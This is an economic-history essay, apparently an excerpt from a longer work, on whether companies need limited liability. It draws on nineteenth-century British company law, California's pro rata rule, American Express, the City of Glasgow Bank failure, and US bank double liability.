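In 1844 Parliament allowed companies to incorporate by registering, without an Act of their own. Registration made the company a legal person but left its shareholders liable without limit. A second Act that year let creditors, with the court's permission, close an insolvent company and collect from its shareholders. For the first time, a British company could easily have legal personality without limited liability, and people began to argue about whether shareholders should have limited liability too.

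Supporters of unlimited liability said that it made companies better run, because rich shareholders with a lot to lose would watch the managers. They also said that limiting it would encourage recklessness. But Freeman and his colleagues found that many unincorporated companies refused to let shareholders see the accounts, and that shareholders often did not understand their rights, so fraud and incompetence could go unnoticed even when shareholders had good reason to watch the managers.

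The case for general limited liability rested largely on freedom of contract. John Stuart Mill argued in *Principles of Political Economy* that if investors announced they would be liable only for the capital they had subscribed, and people chose to deal with them on those terms, the law had no good reason to interfere. This argument works well for lenders and suppliers, but not for involuntary creditors, such as people a company injures. In 1854 the majority of a royal commission advised against general limited liability, but Parliament introduced it the following year.

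The Limited Liability Act of 1855 applied to companies with at least 25 members and required them to put the word "Limited" in their names as a warning to creditors. In 1856 Parliament cut the minimum to seven members. The Companies Act of 1862 brought the rules together and let founders limit each member's liability to the unpaid part of their shares, limit it to a sum the member promised to contribute if the company closed, or leave it unlimited. Banks came under separate rules until 1858.

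Company registrations rose after 1856, as Easterbrook and Fischel's theory predicts, but the rise is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Parliament made companies easier to form at the same time as it limited shareholders' liability, and the number of companies had already been growing quickly for decades.

The Acts did not end shareholders' exposure either. Companies still relied on uncalled capital, partly because they needed cash gradually and partly because it reassured lenders. Some canal and railway companies had at first called up only 10 to 20% of the share price. The proportion paid rose to between 50 and 70% by the third quarter of the nineteenth century. In 1897 it still averaged only 70% in a sample that Harris compiled with Timothy Guinnane, Naomi Lamoreaux and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal. At that average, a company that had received £70,000 from its shareholders could demand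 another £30,000, though they might not be able to pay it. Uncalled capital lost its reputation as a protection for creditors in the twentieth century, and companies largely stopped using it.

Harris stresses that British companies moved to fully paid shares by choice, without any statute requiring it. This fits Easterbrook and Fischel's argument from survival, at least for lenders, who could have refused to deal with such companies. But the move took more than half a century, so companies hardly had an urgent need for a form of limited liability in which shareholders had nothing more to pay on their shares.

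*Putting the Corporation in its Place* (2007), by the same four scholars, found that the ordinary corporation did not suit many small and medium-sized businesses in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Once these firms could become private limited companies, which combine legal personality and limited liability with the flexible internal rules of a partnership, most chose not to be ordinary corporations. Many owners who already knew one another therefore wanted limited liability, and a theory about crowds of passive shareholders does not explain why. They may have preferred that someone else bear the loss if the business failed.

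## What happened in American states that kept unlimited liability?

American states allow a comparison that Britain does not, because each state writes its own company law, while Parliament changed the law for most British companies at once. For much of the nineteenth century, shareholders in some states were liable for company debts while those in neighbouring states were not. *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2000) describes a lot of experimenting by states. Several made shareholders liable for two or three times what they had invested, and Minnesota kept double liability into the 1920s. New York gave workers particular protection, and in 2000 its law still made a company's ten largest shareholders jointly and severally liable for unpaid wages.

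### Massachusetts and its neighbours

In 1808 Massachusetts passed a general statute that made shareholders in manufacturing companies liable without limit, and it kept the rule until 1830. New Hampshire adopted limited liability in 1816 and Rhode Island not until 1847, according to Carney's *Limited Liability* (1998), which takes some of its Massachusetts history from Dodd's *The Evolution of Limited Liability in American Industry* (1948). New York offered manufacturers limited liability in 1811, but about fifteen years later its courts interpreted the statute as imposing double liability.

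If investors had refused to put money into companies with unlimited liability, manufacturing should have moved to New Hampshire. But Carney describes Massachusetts as the dominant industrial state. This isn't conclusive, because Massachusetts had other advantages. Its judges also disliked the 1808 statute and interpreted it narrowly, so shareholders may have been safer than the statute suggests.

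By contrast, Weinstein summarises Forbes's 1986 study of early New England as finding that limited liability improved companies' access to capital. Massachusetts legislators would have agreed, since they changed the state's law for fear that capital would leave for other states (Econlib's *Hummel on Moss* (2013)).

Capital leaving for a neighbouring state is weak evidence for Milei's claim that companies need limited liability, because it shows only what investors prefer when they have a choice. Suppose a Boston merchant can buy shares in two similar mills, one in Massachusetts and one in New Hampshire, and he could lose his house only by investing in the Massachusetts one. He will choose New Hampshire, or demand a lower price for the Massachusetts shares. If every state had the Massachusetts rule, he might well buy the shares anyway, because his alternatives would be no safer.

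Forbes also noticed that British businesses were slow to use limited liability once it became available. Thirty years after the 1855 Act, only about 10% of the important firms in England had incorporated. Forbes concluded that English entrepreneurs found limited liability less useful than Americans did, but could not explain why.

### California's rule

California kept pro rata unlimited liability from its first constitution in 1849 until 1931, by which time large companies with many passive shareholders were common. Creditors could sue shareholders without suing the company first, and a shareholder who paid could not get the money back from the company.

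Founders could not avoid this liability by registering in Nevada, because California applied the same rule to debts that companies registered elsewhere ran up in California. The US Supreme Court upheld this against a New York shareholder in a New York company, but an English court refused to enforce the rule against an English shareholder.

In practice the rule was milder than it sounds, for three reasons:

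- Liability for a debt ended three years after the company took it on. If a company defaulted on a ten-year loan in its fifth year, the shareholders owed nothing.
- A creditor could give up the right to pursue shareholders as part of a contract.
- Collecting meant suing shareholders individually, which was rarely worth it. Weinstein found no case of a creditor even trying to collect from the shareholders of a publicly traded California company.

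California abandoned unlimited liability in two steps. In November 1928 voters let the legislature offer limited liability to companies that put "Limited" or "Ltd." at the end of their names, and the change took effect in August 1929. In November 1930 voters removed the old rule from the constitution, and a new corporate code gave limited liability to companies generally from August 1931, though not to banks.

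### What happened to share prices

Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, found no evidence that the reform affected share prices. In a 2000 draft, he compared the six California companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange, all utilities or oil companies, with eight similar companies from other states. He examined twelve months between 1927 and 1931 in which the reform moved forward, for example because a bill passed or voters approved an amendment. If investors valued limited liability, the California shares should have done unusually well in those months, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

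California shares did better than expected by an average of 0.2 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. They did about 19 points worse than expected in November 1928, when voters approved the first amendment, and about 17 points better in January 1929, when legislators introduced the bills to carry it out. Daily prices show that the January gain came in the last few days of the month, well after the bills appeared. Weinstein also checked dozens of smaller California companies and found no general gain, though many of their shares sold for less than a dollar and the price records were poor.

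Weinstein's test is not very sensitive. His figures imply a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 2 percentage points a month. If limited liability had raised share prices by 20%, spread evenly over the twelve months, the monthly gain would have been less than 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Californians had also been discussing the reform for years, so share prices may already have reflected some of its expected effect.

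Companies' actions are better evidence of how seriously directors took unlimited liability. From August 1929 a California company could get limited liability by changing its by-laws (its internal rules) to add one word, such as "Ltd.", to its name. Of the six companies on the New York exchange, only Southern California Edison did so. The board minutes of Pacific Lighting from 1926 to 1932 contain no discussion of the subject, although the board adopted another by-law change that the same 1928 ballot had made possible. Across the state, the number of companies changing their names for any reason fell by more than 15% in the year to June 1930, while new incorporations rose by about 2%. Some boards may have been waiting for the general reform, but directors who thought their shareholders were in real danger would hardly have waited two years to change the company's name.

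### Reading a null result

Limited liability might have added nothing to share prices because lenders and suppliers raised their charges enough to cancel out the gain, as Weinstein expected and as Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning roughly predicts. Or the old rule might have had so little effect in practice that removing it changed nothing. Weinstein's evidence on uncollected debts supports the second explanation. If it is right, we can learn little from California about a pro rata rule that courts actually enforce.

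There is even less evidence from California about involuntary creditors. Weinstein searched for class actions over wrongful harm against California companies between 1900 and 1928 and found none, and nobody he read in the debate over the new code mentioned such harm. The share prices of existing companies also couldn't show how many companies were never founded because of unlimited liability. He found only weak evidence on that question. Between 1931 and 1934 the number of companies filing federal tax returns rose in California and fell in Arizona, Nevada and Oregon, but California's economy was also stronger.

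Bargeron and Lehn also studied California and concluded that the liability rule did matter. Their working paper, excerpted at length in Derecho Mercantil España's *La relevancia de la responsabilidad limitada* (2012), compares California companies with companies elsewhere before 1931. Shares in companies outside California changed hands more than five times as often. In October 1929, the month of the crash, California shares lost 12% more than expected, against 3% for the others. Bargeron and Lehn take this as a sign that investors feared for their personal assets. The California companies also ran less risky businesses.

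The trading result is a problem for Hansmann and Kraakman, whose case for a pro rata rule depends on people trading shares about as freely as they do now. Such a large gap is hard to dismiss, even if other differences between the companies, such as their size or the exchange they traded on, explain some of it. The gap is compatible with Weinstein's result, because shares can be harder to sell without the company being worth noticeably less. The lower business risk is what defenders of shareholder liability had always promised, though it could also mean that California companies passed up good investments.

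### Who wanted the change

*Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers* (Weinstein, 2005) attributes the state's move to limited liability to lawyers. A State Bar committee drafted the new code. Its minutes, which Weinstein describes in the 2000 draft, show that members expected from the start to recommend limited liability and never commissioned a study of whether unlimited liability did any harm.

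Speakers at the committee's meetings said that New York lawyers told clients to avoid California shares and that California businesses were registering elsewhere. Weinstein points out that registering elsewhere did not avoid liability for business done in California. He also checked a claim that utilities used out-of-state holding companies to avoid the rule, and found that 25 of the 30 holding companies owned utilities in several states, so they had other reasons to exist. Supporters of ending the rule argued that the threat of liability scared investors away, but also that creditors hardly ever used it. Both can be true if investors worry too much, but nobody on the committee investigated whether they did.

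The only organised group still opposed to limited liability was the San Francisco Association of Credit Men, which represented firms that sold goods on credit. The bankers' association took no position on the change for ordinary companies. A bank could ask the main shareholder to guarantee a loan, but a paper merchant could hardly demand a guarantee with every order. Such suppliers were nearly as exposed as involuntary creditors, even though they had agreed to deal with the company.

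Lawyers' motives are less clear. More California incorporations would mean more work, but local lawyers would lose the advantage of understanding a rule that no other state had. Weinstein suggests that lawyers with large out-of-state clients may have had the most to gain. Much of the public case for limited liability was that modern states had it and California should be modern. Voters were not very interested, and only two of the 21 propositions on the 1928 ballot attracted fewer votes than this one.

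### American Express and the salad oil fraud

American Express kept unlimited liability for even longer. It began around 1850 as an unincorporated joint-stock company that carried parcels, later prospered by selling money orders and travellers' cheques, and did not incorporate until June 1965. Its shareholders were liable for its debts in proportion to their holdings, yet it had as many as 25,000 of them. *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability* (Grossman, 1995) studied trading in the shares during the 1950s. Carney reports that Grossman found them neither hard to sell nor strangely priced.

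Professional investors bought American Express shares too. In October 1963, 25 investment funds held 6.3% of the company, according to *Don’t Leave Home Without It* (Weinstein 2005), a draft of *Don't Buy Shares without It* (2008). But the company had not needed to sell new shares to raise money. Its directors liked that it was unincorporated because they could choose their own successors and did not have to hold shareholder meetings or publish results. So American Express is good evidence that people will trade shares with pro rata liability, but not that a company can raise a lot of money by selling them.

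The liability became a serious threat in November 1963. A warehousing subsidiary had certified that Anthony DeAngelis, a vegetable oil trader, had about 850 million pounds of oil in tanks in New Jersey, and lenders had accepted the certificates as security. The tanks contained mostly water. DeAngelis had fitted small cylinders of oil beneath the hatches so that an inspector's dipstick came up oily, and he was paying the subsidiary's inspectors.

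When his business collapsed, American Express shares fell from $60 to $30 within days. At the end of December the *New York Times* reported that claims might reach $150 million, when the company's stock market value was about $162 million. The subsidiary had started with $100,000 of capital, so the claimants' main hope was to pierce the corporate veil and make American Express pay.

If they had won the full $150 million, and the company could have raised only the $79 million of equity on its books, the shortfall would have been about $16 for each of the roughly 4.4 million shares. Someone with 100 shares, worth $3,875 on 31 December, would have owed another $1,600. That would have hurt, but it wouldn't have ruined most shareholders.

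People kept buying the shares after the news. Some mutual funds sold, but others bought more, and 44 institutions held about 301,000 shares at the end of the year. This does not fit the prediction that shares with unlimited liability end up with people who have nothing to lose, though that prediction applies most strongly under joint and several liability.

The company denied that it owed anything legally but said it had a moral obligation, and it wanted to protect its name. It settled for $60 million, or $32 million after tax. The fall in its share price from $60 to $30 had cut the total value of the shares by about $130 million, roughly four times the final cost. Investors could not have known how small the settlement would be, and they had reason to fear that customers would stop trusting the company's travellers' cheques. It is therefore impossible to tell from the share price alone how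 much of the fall came from fear of being personally liable for the company's debts.

American Express was already planning to incorporate when the salad oil fraud delayed it. The New York law that allowed it to incorporate in 1965 protected shareholders only against later obligations, so they were still liable for claims from the fraud. Weinstein examined the share price around each step, from the first private meeting with the governor's lawyer to the day of incorporation, and found no convincing gain. The price rose on some dates and fell on others, sometimes the opposite of what would be expected if investors valued limited liability.

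The shares did become less sensitive to the stock market. Before shareholders approved the plan, the price moved about one for one with the market, and afterwards it moved by between a third and a half less. This makes sense because shareholders who cannot be billed for the company's debts have less to lose in a slump, and creditors bear more of the loss. Incorporating also made mergers easier and ended the awkwardness of being the last company of its kind. Both should have raised the share price, so the lack of a clear rise is more striking, although one company's share price is a noisy measure.

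### Where protection did raise investment

The strongest evidence that protection from creditors can raise investment comes from married couples in the American South in the 1840s. Under the common law, a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could seize it if his business failed. Several Southern states passed laws that protected the property of newly married women from their husbands' creditors. The laws did not give the wives control over that property (Koudijs and Salisbury 2015, *Marrying for Money*).

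In *Limited liability and investment* (2020), Koudijs and Salisbury compared couples who married after their state passed a law protecting wives' property from creditors with couples from the same state who had married before it. Investment in risky business projects rose when most of the couple's property came from the husband and fell when most came from the wife.

Suppose two couples each have $10,000. In the first, the husband brought $8,000 to the marriage and the wife $2,000. Lenders can still seize his $8,000 if his business fails, so they keep lending, and the couple can take more risk because her $2,000 is safe. In the second, the husband brought $2,000 and the wife $8,000. This couple has more protection, but lenders can now seize only $2,000. Lenders know that a borrower with so little at stake may be careless with their money, so they lend less or charge more.

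This is a better comparison than the others because both groups lived in the same state under otherwise similar laws, and the date of the wedding determined who was protected. It still has weaknesses. The laws may have influenced who married whom, which Koudijs and Salisbury examined in the 2015 version, and a household that borrows to expand a business differs from a company that sells shares to strangers. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran 2021) applied the same idea to bankers in New England and found no evidence that protection raised firms' investment in the surrounding counties.

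The Southern result also suggests when limited liability is likely to help a company borrow. A company whose owners have put in plenty of money resembles the first couple. Ana, Ben and Carla's drone business has $100,000 in it, and creditors can't reach the rest of the owners' wealth, so it is closer to the second couple.

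## How did British banks work when shareholders were liable without limit?

Most British banks of the mid-nineteenth century had hundreds or thousands of passive shareholders, each jointly and severally liable for everything the bank owed. If any companies needed limited liability to raise money from strangers, these banks should have. On Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning, rich people should have avoided the shares, and few people should have traded them.

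The model for these banks came from Scotland. Three Edinburgh banks had state charters and limited liability, so merchants in other towns set up partnerships instead. Because Scottish law treated a partnership as a legal person, partners could sell their shares without dissolving it. The partnerships then admitted as many investors as they needed and left the decisions to a few managers (Goodhart and Postel-Vinay, 2024, *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform*).

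Until 1826, English banks could have only about six partners, which kept them small. Sixty of them failed in 1825. In 1826 Parliament let English banks have any number of shareholders, all liable without limit, as it had done for Irish banks the year before. By 1875 the average Scottish bank had 1,253 shareholders, the average Irish bank 1,535 and the average English provincial bank 422.

### Bagehot's prediction

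The journalist Walter Bagehot, who later edited *The Economist*, wrote that people who joined unlimited banks had "very commonly but few acres and few shillings". He admitted that many banks still had rich owners, but he expected them to sell to poorer people until the depositors' guarantee was worth nothing. More than a century later, Halpern and his colleagues also argued that joint and several liability moves shares towards people with little to lose.

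Hickson and Turner (2002), in *The Trading of Unlimited Liability Bank Shares*, ask who loses when a rich shareholder sells to a poor one, leaving less wealth to cover the bank's deposits. Depositors lose if they don't notice the change. If they do notice, they demand more interest, which the remaining shareholders pay. Those shareholders therefore have a reason to stop the sale, if they can.

Bank directors could refuse share transfers. The Irish Act of 1825 required their consent for every transfer, and English founders wrote the same condition into their banks' deeds, although their Act did not require it. Directors often held many shares themselves, so they would have been among the first to pay for a careless decision.

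Selling shares did not end a shareholder's liability. In England and Ireland, sellers stayed liable for three years for any debts that the current shareholders could not cover, or for one year if the bank had registered under the Companies Act of 1862. In Scotland, sellers stayed liable for debts that the bank had taken on while they held the shares. Hickson and Turner argue that shareholders could not easily have promised depositors this without a law, because they could have deleted the promise from the bank's deed just when the bank got into trouble.

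Depositors could also find out whose wealth backed the bank. The Ulster Banking Company in Belfast printed its shareholders' names in its annual report, and the *London Gazette*, the official newspaper, carried lists for other banks. Parliament later banned people from selling bank shares they did not own. One suggestion in Acheson and Turner's *The secondary market for bank shares in nineteenth-century Britain* (2008) is that the ban's real purpose was to let customers see exactly who the shareholders were.

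### Who bought the shares

Hickson and Turner tested Bagehot's prediction on the Ulster bank, where it should have been likely to hold because people with little money could afford the shares. A share cost about £10 in 1874, compared with an average of £78 at six other Irish unlimited banks. Hickson and Turner traced 1,290 people and couples who acquired shares between October 1874 and December 1879, and found wills for 444 of them.

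These investors left an average of £5,368 and a median of £1,971. In a sample of 2,189 people who left wills in Ireland in 1889, the average was £2,277 and the median only £239. Most people who died in Ireland left no will, so even this sample was wealthier than the general population. Merchants, professionals and gentlemen living on rents acquired more than half of the shares, and tradesmen about 1%.

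When a large Scottish bank failed in October 1878, everyone could see how dangerous the shares were. Even so, people who acquired Ulster shares after that were, if anything, slightly richer than those who had acquired them before, leaving an average of £6,369 when they died. Nearly half of the shares that changed hands over the whole period were gifts, mostly to relatives with the same surname.

The committee that approved share transfers at the Ulster met about every two weeks. The 20 men who served on it or as directors during these years owned nearly 22% of the bank and included its five largest shareholders. About 92% of investors lived within ten miles of a branch, where somebody probably knew how much money they had.

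The wills cover only about a third of the investors, and people without property were less likely to leave a will, so the sample probably makes the group look richer than it was. Hickson and Turner also studied only one bank. But Turner (2009) reached a similar conclusion from the records of English and Welsh banks. The quality of their shareholders did not decline until limited liability arrived, and he attributes this to the directors' power over share transfers.

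It is harder to say how often directors used that power. Of the 16 banks whose trading records Acheson and Turner collected, only the Sheffield and Rotherham recorded any refusals. It recorded ten, one of them because of "the purchaser's circumstances not being satisfactory". Directors at the other banks may have approved everyone, or, as Acheson and Turner suggest, people may not have bothered agreeing to buy shares when the directors were sure to refuse them.

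### Whether people could trade them

Because vetting takes time, unlimited liability could have made shares hard to trade, as Easterbrook and Fischel argued, even if Bagehot was wrong about who owned them. The Ulster bank's shares traded little. In 1875 people bought 4,653 of its 100,000 shares, less than 5%.

Limited liability did not make bank shares trade more. Acheson and Turner compared eight banks in the five years before and after each limited its shareholders' liability. Trading rose significantly only at the Leicestershire and the Sheffield and Rotherham, the two banks that split their shares into smaller units at the same time. At the Union Bank of London, the largest English bank in the comparison, a smaller proportion of the shares changed hands after the switch.

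Most of these banks kept some extra liability and went on vetting buyers, which might explain why trading in their shares changed so little. But the Sheffield and Hallamshire dropped the extra liability completely, and its trading hardly changed either. The number and spread of a bank's shareholders affected trading much more than its liability rules did. *Does Limited Liability Matter?* also concludes that liability rules appear to be irrelevant to how easily people could trade bank shares.

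This is better evidence than the trading gap between Californian companies and others, because Acheson and Turner compared each bank with itself.

Acheson and Turner found in *The impact of limited liability on ownership and control* that after an Irish bank converted to limited liability in 1883, its shares spread to more kinds of people in more places. However, shareholders' portfolios were hardly more diversified than before, so the benefit Manne expected from limited liability did not appear.

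### Why banks kept unlimited liability

Banks could choose limited liability from 1858, but most established banks did not want it. In 1875 Britain and Ireland still had 82 unlimited banks and 52 limited ones. Among those who gave their opinions to a royal commission in 1854, lawyers, academics and MPs tended to favour limited liability for banks, while bank executives were more likely to oppose it.

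Depositors had no insurance, so the shareholders' wealth was one of the best guarantees a bank could offer them. *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* (2015), a Bank of England article by Button, Knott and colleagues, reports that limited banks had to hold more capital than unlimited ones to make up for the weaker guarantee. An unlimited bank that adopted limited liability while its rivals did not might also have lost depositors to them.

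Easterbrook and Fischel treat the survival of limited liability as evidence that it suits companies and their lenders. By the same reasoning, unlimited liability suited banks for at least twenty years. So the first step in Milei's argument, that large pooled investment needs limited liability, is false as a general rule.

Banks had an unusual reason to accept unlimited liability, because their creditors were also their customers and gave them more business for accepting it. Ana, Ben and Carla's drone company would not win more customers by promising that its owners would pay the people its drones hit.

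### The City of Glasgow Bank

In June 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank looked healthy. It had 133 branches, the third-largest network in the United Kingdom, and reported about £1.5 million of equity, or 13% of its assets. The directors announced a good dividend.

Four borrowers, mostly merchants trading with India and Australasia, accounted for three-quarters of the bank's loans. They owed nearly £6 million, against security worth £4.3 million less. Accountants who later examined the books found that the bank had recorded some of this security at values apparently supplied by the borrowers. It had also lost about £1 million on investments such as an American railway and land in New Zealand and Australia.

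The directors hid all this by understating the bank's loans and overstating its cash and safe investments. The bank also bought its own shares to support the price, which did not fall much before the end.

By September rumours were spreading and investors had stopped lending to the bank. It asked the other Scottish banks for help, but they insisted on seeing its accounts first and then refused. It closed at the beginning of October. The accountants concluded that it owed £5.2 million more than it had.

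In November the liquidators demanded that the bank's 1,819 shareholders pay £500 for every £100 of stock they held. The bank had £1 million of stock, so this would have raised about £5 million, nearly the whole shortfall, if everyone had paid. Only a third of the shareholders could pay in full.

Because liability was joint and several, shareholders who still had money had to cover the rest. In April 1879 the liquidators demanded another £2,250 for every £100 of stock. Someone with £100 of stock owed £2,750 in total, on top of losing the investment. Under a pro rata rule the bill would have been about £520, but depositors would not have been repaid in full.

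The third of shareholders who had met the first call paid almost three-quarters of the shortfall. Only 254 of the 1,819 shareholders were still solvent at the end. Depositors and holders of the bank's notes got all their money back.

Newspapers portrayed the shareholders as poor people with tiny savings, and donors had given nearly £380,000 to a relief fund by 1882. In *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*, Acheson and Turner (2008) found no support in ownership records for the belief that the owners had very modest means. This fits the figures for Ulster, where the typical investor had £1,971 at death and was well off by Irish standards, but could not have paid £2,750.

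### Who tried to get out

Acheson and Turner also looked for the panic selling that people believed had followed the failure, but found no evidence that shareholders in other banks dumped their shares. Share trading did not change at the English banks for which records survive. It rose substantially at three Scottish banks, but the proportion of poorer shareholders in the big Scottish banks did not increase immediately afterwards.

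The liquidators still worried about this, and forced the small Caledonian Bank to stop trading. The Caledonian had lent money to a whisky distillery and held £400 of City of Glasgow stock, registered in the Caledonian's name, as security. When the Caledonian's own shareholders started selling, the liquidators feared that poorer people would buy the shares and that the bank would then be unable to pay what it owed them. It owed them only £11,000, or 27.5 times £400, but the stoppage cost it a further £62,970, and it never fully recovered.

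Some of the City of Glasgow Bank's directors had reduced their holdings well before it failed. Lewis Potter had £10,000 of stock when he joined the board and had cut this to £1,200 by 1874. John Stewart sold £5,000 of his £6,000 in January 1878, nine months before the bank closed. Directors had to hold at least £900, which Goodhart and Postel-Vinay think was too low. The minimum also did not guarantee that a director had his own money at stake, since the other directors persuaded John Innes Wright to join the board and borrow from the bank to buy the stock he needed.

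Vetting share transfers worked well at the Ulster, but it depended on directors who had a lot to lose and wanted to keep the bank sound. At the City of Glasgow, the people who could reject weak shareholders had lent one of them the money to buy shares.

### What the shareholders could see

Shareholders in the City of Glasgow Bank had everything at stake but almost no information about how the directors ran it. They received a balance sheet once a year, prepared by the directors, who after 1864 dropped even the short summary that had come with it. Robert Brown, a merchant with £5,000 of stock, learned no more than anyone else. Defenders of unlimited liability had argued that shareholders with so much to lose would watch the managers, but one shareholder wrote to the *Glasgow Herald* about directors "whose doings, had we but known of, would have been stopped long ago".

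Honest accounts would have helped, but Goodhart and Postel-Vinay doubt that they would have revealed all the problems. They point out that banks still have subtle, legal ways of overstating the value of their assets. Other bankers had heard more than the accounts showed. As early as 1871, someone had warned the Treasurer of the Bank of Scotland about a possible crisis at the City of Glasgow Bank.

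The directors did have the information, and they were liable without limit too. A court convicted all seven directors of publishing balance sheets they knew were false. Potter and the manager, Robert Stronach, went to prison for 18 months and the others for eight months. The threat of losing everything and going to prison did not stop them, so a different liability rule may not have either.

Goodhart and Postel-Vinay answer that some of the directors may have had little left to lose. Four directors owed the bank money, including William Taylor, who owed £73,460. For someone in that position, closing the bad accounts might have meant certain ruin, while lending more offered at least a chance that the borrowers would recover. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". The explanation is plausible, but nobody knows how rich the directors were. If it is right, unlimited liability encourages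 care only while the people in charge still have something to lose.

### Reserve liability

Parliament responded with the Companies Act of 1879, which added a compromise called *reserve liability*. If a bank failed, each shareholder would owe at most a fixed multiple of their investment. Managers could not draw on this money while the bank was running, as they could with ordinary uncalled capital, so it would still be available to depositors after a failure.

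In 1885 shareholders could owe, on average, nearly twice what they had paid in through reserve liability alone, and more than three times with uncalled capital included. Someone with £100 in an average bank could lose the £100 and about £300 more, instead of the £2,750 that the City of Glasgow's shareholders had to pay. The amount a shareholder could owe no longer depended on how rich the other shareholders were.

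This suited the banks, whose shareholders were demanding protection but whose depositors still wanted a guarantee. The change was quick, as the figures in *Does Limited Liability Matter?*, which Button and colleagues reproduce, show:

| Liability of shareholders | British banks in 1849 | 1869 | 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 141 | 89 | 2 |
| Reserve | – | – | 77 |
| Limited | 5 | 47 | 45 |

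The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Stafford Northcote, defended the Act with Bagehot's argument that wealthy people would leave unlimited banks and an inferior class of shareholder would replace them. The evidence now suggests this was not happening. The better argument was that ordinary shareholders could not control a risk that might ruin them.

That argument doesn't apply to directors, as some people said at the time. William Mitchell, a Scottish solicitor, proposed limiting the liability of ordinary shareholders but not of directors, since only directors could check whether the bank was sound. Joseph McKenna, an MP, moved an amendment to do this. Northcote rejected it at once because he thought it would discourage good directors. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay reply that unlimited banks had never had trouble finding good directors. They would like senior bankers today to face double or triple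 liability, based on their earnings in good years, with restrictions on borrowing from the bank. Given what happened in Glasgow, the restrictions matter as much as the multiple.

Parliament instead relied on outside auditors, requiring annual audits of banks that registered with limited liability under the Act. One MP, Bristowe, objected that auditors could not possibly examine all of a bank's accounts.

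Banks in England and Wales held safer assets after their shareholders' liability shrank. The share of their assets in cash and other safe, easily sold forms rose from just under 30% in 1878 to a little over 40% by the end of the century, and they lent less to industry. Moral hazard should have led them to take more risk, but fear after the 1878 banking crisis and the new audits may have outweighed the weaker liability.

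Banks also grew after 1879, when a long series of mergers began. Unlimited liability had kept them fairly small and local, because directors could not investigate thousands of distant share buyers and investors feared the debts of a very large bank. The City of Glasgow Bank had more than 400 shareholders in Glasgow and only about 20 in London. By 1921 the five largest banks had an average of more than 53,000 shareholders each. This growth is the best evidence from British banking for the view that companies need limited liability, although shareholders in the merging banks could still owe a capped amount beyond what they had paid, through uncalled capital and reserve liability.

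Insurance companies kept similar arrangements. In 1880 about 97% of British insurers had uncalled capital, and their shareholders could owe an average of £5.67 for every £1 paid in, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Why did shareholder liability disappear?* (2024). That average fell to £1.39 by 1930 and a penny by 1965.

Bank shareholders' guarantee to depositors shrank mostly because deposits grew faster than shareholders' commitments, especially during the inflation of the First World War. Shareholders' money, including what they could still be asked to pay, covered about 70% of deposits in 1885 but 15% by 1921. By the 1930s some Bank of England staff thought that demanding money from shareholders during a crisis might make the crisis worse. British banks gave up the last of their reserve liability and uncalled capital in the 1950s.

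## Did double liability make American banks safer?

When Britain introduced reserve liability in 1879, most American bank shareholders already had double liability, which meant that if their bank failed, they could have to pay up to the par value of their shares on top of losing their investment. The United States offers better evidence than Britain on whether such a rule makes companies more careful, because neighbouring states had different rules for similar banks and many of those banks failed.

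### From failure to payment

Congress created national banks in 1863 and 1864, under a federal regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, and borrowed the liability clause from New York. Senator John Sherman, who proposed the clause, predicted that a second payment would make creditors' protection "ample beyond all danger". Tufts and Tufts (2021) point out in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* that Sherman left future Congresses to decide how to collect the money.

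States also chartered banks, and many copied the rule. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, count 31 states with double liability in 1910. Colorado had triple liability, and California's bank shareholders had unlimited liability. By 1929, 38 states had double liability or something stricter. Double liability was a cheap way to regulate banks, and 32 of the 39 states that adopted it at some point did so before they had a banking department.

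Suppose Fay owns ten $100 shares in a national bank that has issued 1,000 of them. The bank owes its depositors $900,000 when it fails. The Comptroller appoints a receiver, an official who takes over the bank, sells its loans and buildings, and pays its creditors. If the sales bring in $860,000 after costs, depositors are $40,000 short, so the receiver can demand $40 a share. Fay loses her shares and owes $400.

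Now suppose the sales bring in only $600,000. The shortfall is $300,000, but the receiver cannot demand more than $100 a share, so Fay owes $1,000 and all the shareholders together owe $100,000. Asset sales alone would pay depositors 67 cents on the dollar. If the receiver also collects 52% of what shareholders owe, the overall rate for national banks, depositors get 72 cents.

The limit depended on the shares' par value, not on what Fay paid. If she had bought her shares for $150 each, she would lose $1,500 and owe at most another $1,000. She also wouldn't owe anything for another shareholder who couldn't pay, since the statute made shareholders liable "equally and ratably, and not for one another". Because of that clause, American shareholders didn't face the second round of demands that ruined so many people in Glasgow.

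Because a receivership could take years, the courts let the Comptroller make several demands on shareholders as the size of the loss became clear, and charge interest to those who paid late. The courts did not let shareholders subtract their own deposits from what they owed. If Fay had $1,000 on deposit in the second example, she would have to pay the receiver $1,000 and then wait with the other depositors for her $724.

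### Collection and escape

Up to 1939, receivers demanded $181 million from the shareholders of failed national banks and collected $95 million. According to Tufts and Tufts, this was 16% of what depositors and other unsecured creditors received. Those creditors got back 63 cents on the dollar. Without the shareholders' payments they would have got about 53 cents. Even if every shareholder had paid in full, they would have got only about 72 cents, so Sherman was wrong to call the protection "ample".

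Mitchener and Richardson report a more favourable estimate, made in 1992 by the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller. Macey and Miller found that double liability recovered $68.4 million between 1865 and 1934, or 28.3% of creditors' total losses. The percentages differ partly because Macey and Miller compared the money recovered with what creditors lost, while Tufts and Tufts compared it with the larger sum that creditors were paid.

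The share that receivers collected from shareholders varied widely from bank to bank. In a tenth of the receiverships where shareholders owed something, the receiver collected less than 18% of what they owed, and in another tenth more than 85%. Receivers collected 85% of what they demanded in Delaware and 75% in Massachusetts, but 25% in Nevada and 16% in the District of Columbia.

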